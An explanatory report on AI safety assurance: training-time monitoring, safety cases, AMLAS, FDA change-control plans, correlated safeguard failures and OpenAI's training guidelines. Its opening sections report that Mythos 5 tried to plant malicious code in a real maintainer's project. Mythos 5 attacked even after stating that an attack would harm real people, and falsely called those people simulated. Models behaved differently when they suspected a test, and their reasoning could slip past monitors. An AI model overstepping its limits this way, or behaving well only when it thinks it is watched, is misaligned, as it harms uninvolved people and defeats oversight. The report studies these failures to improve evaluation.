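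Monitoring during training can catch rare behaviour that tests of a checkpoint would miss. If a model misbehaves in one of 100,000 attempts, a test with 3,000 attempts has a 97% chance of finding nothing. A training run with 10 million attempts would contain about 100 cases. These cases help only if the monitor recognises them and the developer investigates the cause instead of just training the model until the alarms stop.

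### When the model recognises the test

The UK AI Security Institute's investigation of one of its own tests shows how hard it can be to interpret a model's behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model described the people it targeted as invented characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

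The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some runs, the model continued the task from this summary in a simulation with no internet access. In others, the researchers asked it about the situation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 30%.

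Asking a model which actions would be wrong is a poor stage gate, because the model may take those actions anyway. Six of the seven models in this comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they stated that attacking would do real harm. The models ran with their cybersecurity classifiers switched off, so the results concern the models' own tendencies and not the complete products.

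The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack, which would normally be a good result at a gate. However, its reasoning more often mentioned that this might be an alignment test, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the progress in newer models comes from better training and how much from recognising tests. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

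Believing that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse, since it may conclude that nobody will get hurt. An evaluator might then dismiss the bad behaviour as an artefact of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against this, because Mythos 5 had called real people simulated, often on the basis of invalid arguments. For example, it inferred that a project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files.

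This kind of reasoning can also mislead monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of its own, separate incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified it. In the institute's experiments, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that looks for a stated intention to do harm would find little to flag in the remaining runs.

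Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing them on real work, as OpenAI does when it replays coding records. They can also combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during both training and staff use, and audits in which testers search for misbehaviour. Of these, staff use is the hardest to mistake for a test because the model is doing real work, but by then it already has access to the company's systems.

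## Safety cases that are built in modules and kept up to date

By the time a model reaches a stage gate, its developer may have test results, proofs about some components and months of monitoring records. Somebody then has to judge whether this evidence shows that the system is safe enough to use. Engineers in other industries record that judgement in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Carmakers, hospitals and the offshore oil industry adopted them later.

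### The parts of a case

A safety case divides a top claim into subclaims and supports each one with evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline that attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Poor tools or deliberate underperformance could also explain why a model failed a hacking test, so the argument has to rule out both. A complete case lists its assumptions and its known doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters.

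Suppose the company wants to let its office agent issue refunds of up to €200. The top claim is that, with the current model and tools, fewer than one refund request in 1,000 leads to a wrong payment. A payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong person or exceeds the amount due.

| Branch | Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | The agent proposes a wrong refund for fewer than 1% of requests | No wrong proposals in 300 varied test requests | Test requests resemble real ones | Some customers will try to mislead the agent |
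| Runtime layer | The layer misses fewer than 10% of wrong refunds | It blocked all 29 wrong refunds that testers planted | Every payment passes through the layer, and order records are correct | The agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones |
| Staged release | Fewer than one request in 1,000 leads to a wrong payment | Clerks checked every refund the layer allowed in the first 3,000 requests and found none wrong | Clerks notice wrong refunds | Requests after Christmas may be different |

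The tests and the runtime layer together support the top claim, since 1% × 10% = 0.1%. Each figure holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The multiplication is valid only if the layer's 10% applies to the mistakes this agent makes. The staged release avoids that problem by providing a direct measurement of wrong payments, but this evidence doesn't exist until the agent has started work. Before launch, the case is strong enough for a trial in which clerks check every refund, but probably not for anything more.

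Someone also has to accept the remaining risk. British regulation uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the responsible person may stop reducing the risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Here, one wrong payment of at most €200 in every 1,000 requests costs at most €0.20 per request on average, which a manager can compare with the cost of having clerks check everything.

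### Modules

The payments team is responsible for the €200 cap. In a modular case, that team keeps its own argument and exports one claim from it, that the refund component never pays more than €200 per request, provided that every request has its own number. The complaints team relies on this claim without reading the proof. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way of drawing safety cases, a claim borrowed in this way is called an "away goal". As in a contract between components, the complaints team has to show that every request has its own number, and the payments team can rewrite the refund code without affecting the complaints team's argument if the exported claim stays the same.

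Both teams need to know which version of the claim they are using. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning contracts and interfaces, and updating them along with the model, its training data, its conditions of use and the evidence from operation.

Feakins and colleagues are wary of dividing a case too far. They object to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. If a developer leaves texts about pathogens in the training data, later safeguards have more risk to control. Their own example also has separate branches for two hazards, each with controls during development, deployment and later use. But it seems to differ from those proposals by keeping a single argument about the whole system. In the refund case, somebody has to be responsible for the top claim, because the payments team has no reason to notice that tired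 clerks have stopped reading what they approve.

### What a change reopens

A safety case describes the system at one moment, but the office agent may get a new model within months. A dynamic safety case records which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on. When any of these change, a program uses this record to mark the claims that people must argue again.

- **A new model.** The 300 tests and the 3,000 live requests concern the old model, so both results lapse. The layer's miss rate needs a new argument too, even though nobody has touched the layer, because the new model may make different mistakes. The €200 cap still holds.
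- **A new tool.** If the agent can now issue shopping vouchers, and vouchers don't pass through the layer, the assumption that every payment does so is false. All the old test results are still accurate, but they no longer support the top claim.
- **A changed failure rate.** Suppose a clerk finds one wrong refund in the 3,000 requests. The upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, rises from 0.10% to 0.16%, and the top claim loses its direct support. A trial that allows one failure would need about 4,750 requests, and the company should choose that number before the trial starts.

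*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for such cases but acknowledges several difficulties. Live systems produce more evidence than people can review, automatic revision of an argument is computationally hard, and there are no common standards or adequate tools. Following the links is easier than deciding whether the argument still convinces, which a person must do. A company that edits its agent's instructions every week could create more marked claims than its staff can settle.

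### AMLAS

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism of safety cases for frontier AI is that developers mostly write them at the end of development. Developers then tend to argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The researchers contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

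AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for writing the safety argument during development. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. In each of its six stages, developers fill in part of the argument from a template.

For a car that must stop for pedestrians at a crossing, the developers first work out what the car's safety requires of the image-recognition component. They turn this into requirements they can test, such as how precisely the network must locate a person in each image. Next they justify the data, for instance by showing that it includes enough people at different distances and in poor light. They then justify their choice of network and training method, and verify the trained network on data that its trainers have not seen. Finally, they integrate the network into the car and show that their earlier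 assumptions hold there. If the network fails verification, they return to an earlier stage and revise the argument from there.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS for networks that learn from labelled examples before use. It also works only if someone can derive a requirement for the component from the safety of the whole system. This is feasible for a pedestrian detector, but a general-purpose language model has no single task from which to derive one.

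### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a form of incremental approval for medical AI. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a significant change to a device, but since December 2022 the law has expressly allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

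For example, a company that sells software for finding lung tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least 92% of the tumours in a set of images reserved for testing, with no more false alarms than before. The company could then release the new version without another application, but only if it passed. A version that also looked for heart disease would be outside the plan and need a new application.

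The scheme has been in use since at least February 2020, when the FDA authorised Caption Guidance with such a plan. The program helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The regulator examines the test once instead of examining every result, which saves a lot of effort, but any weakness in the test then affects every later version. The company could similarly allow small edits to its office agent's instructions if the agent passes the 300 requests again. A new model is harder to approve in advance, because it may behave in ways that the old tests were not designed to detect.

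### Safeguards that miss the same failures

Many safety cases rely on several safeguards at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using multiple independent layers so that if one fails, others still work. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that everyone recommends layers and nobody says how much protection a layer adds.

Suppose a rule-based check misses 10% of wrong refunds, and a language-model judge also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the judge misses a tenth of what the check misses, and

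0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of wrong refunds get past both. If the judge misses half of what the check misses, the result is

0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

Each safeguard still misses exactly 10% in its own test, so separate tests can't show which of these figures is right.

The possible error from assuming independence grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how combining independent safety techniques, each with a 1% probability of failure, could reduce the chance that all of them fail to one in ten billion, which takes five techniques. But if 1% of each technique's failures have a cause that defeats all five, the chance of total failure is at least 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is a million times as high. Reliability engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor.

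Measurements on AI safeguards show that shared failures are common. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences that protected one model against an attacker who adapted to them. Failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that the test could measure, with coefficients φ from 0.30 to 0.75. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, the share that gets past both is

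0.01 + 0.09φ,

so correlations of that size would mean between 3.7% and 7.75% instead of 1%.

Nearly all the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. This suggests that hard attacks tend to defeat every defence, even if the defences share no flaw, though the researchers concluded that they could not determine the mechanism from their data. The cause makes little difference to a safety case. Suppose two safeguards each miss 5% of easy attacks and 55% of hard ones, and a tenth of attacks are hard, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.3% of attacks get past both. An attacker who uses only hard attacks gets past both 30% of the time.

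Using models from different companies has limited benefit because their failures tend to coincide. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent, and a majority vote of five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same tendency in 1986 in 27 programs that students wrote separately, so it isn't peculiar to AI.

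Language models that judge other models' work have this problem too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge did better than the panel. By the standard formula for correlated votes, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if the average correlation between their votes is about 0.44. At that level, a thousand judges would be equivalent to only 2.3.

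The company can avoid assuming that its safeguards fail independently by testing them together. If it planted 300 wrong refunds and none got past both the check and the judge, the joint miss rate would be below 1% by the 3/n rule, provided that the planted refunds resemble real wrong refunds, including the ones that are hard to catch.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, a few weeks after its pauses in training, OpenAI proposed applying safety cases to training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal the company calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that each new level of AI capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the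 rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation must cover three technical subjects, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. For alignment, staff and AI agents look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. For containment, the developer keeps attacking its own isolated environments to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. For monitoring, the system must reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

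The review rules are more unusual. A different member of staff looks for holes in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true.

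The guidelines also make the safety case dynamic. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by repeating parts of the training or of the model's run with selected changes, and the company publishes the findings.

This partly answers Feakins and colleagues' complaint, because the argument has to exist while developers can still change the training. But these are initial guidelines, and OpenAI was reportedly still putting them into practice and expecting to revise them within weeks. The individual vetoes are also less independent than they look, because all the reviewers work for the same company and face the same competition, so they may well overlook or excuse the same risks.

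### How a case can mislead

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard example of this confirmation bias is the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork.

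Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and think frontier AI developers could fall into it. They cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that making a safety case properly is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This answers Greenblatt only if developers record unfavourable evidence as carefully as favourable evidence.

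Independent review is the usual remedy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urges governments to support outside organisations that could take part in it. But Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case had approved it without proper scrutiny. Reviewers need time, access to the evidence and the freedom to refuse approval.

A search for defeaters, like OpenAI's dissent report, is probably more useful than general review because it gives someone the job of finding fault. In the refund case, that person might ask what happens if a customer makes two requests about the same order on the same day. Each request has its own number, so the component would pay up to €200 twice without violating the claim the payments team exported. If order records update only overnight, the runtime layer would not detect the second payment either.

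Publishing the assumptions lets outsiders join that search. They may also notice a hazard that the safety case omits. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a safety case may cover only some of the important risks. OpenAI's guidelines provide for publishing the results of investigations, but the safety case goes to internal overseers and auditors.

Another criticism is that a safety case rarely shows how confident anyone should be in its top claim. If the claim depends on five subclaims, each with 95% confidence, confidence in all five together could be as low as 75%. Most doubts don't come with a figure. For example, nobody knows the probability that a hazard is missing from the list, and an invented number would make the case look more precise than it is. Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments and expect many of the quantitative methods from other industries to work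 poorly for frontier AI.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that these remedies are enough for the most capable models. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would end up approving dangerous models. A safety case for deployment also doesn't cover other dangers, such as the theft of a company's methods.

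These objections are much weaker for the refund agent, where the worst single payment is €200 and clerks can count the errors. The harm from a frontier model has no comparable cap. Feakins and colleagues note that if there is even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite, so multiplying probability by severity no longer helps to decide what is acceptable. Westover would use simpler restrictions for now, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. A regulator could enforce that ban without judging any safety argument, but the ban would hold back safe models as well as dangerous ones.
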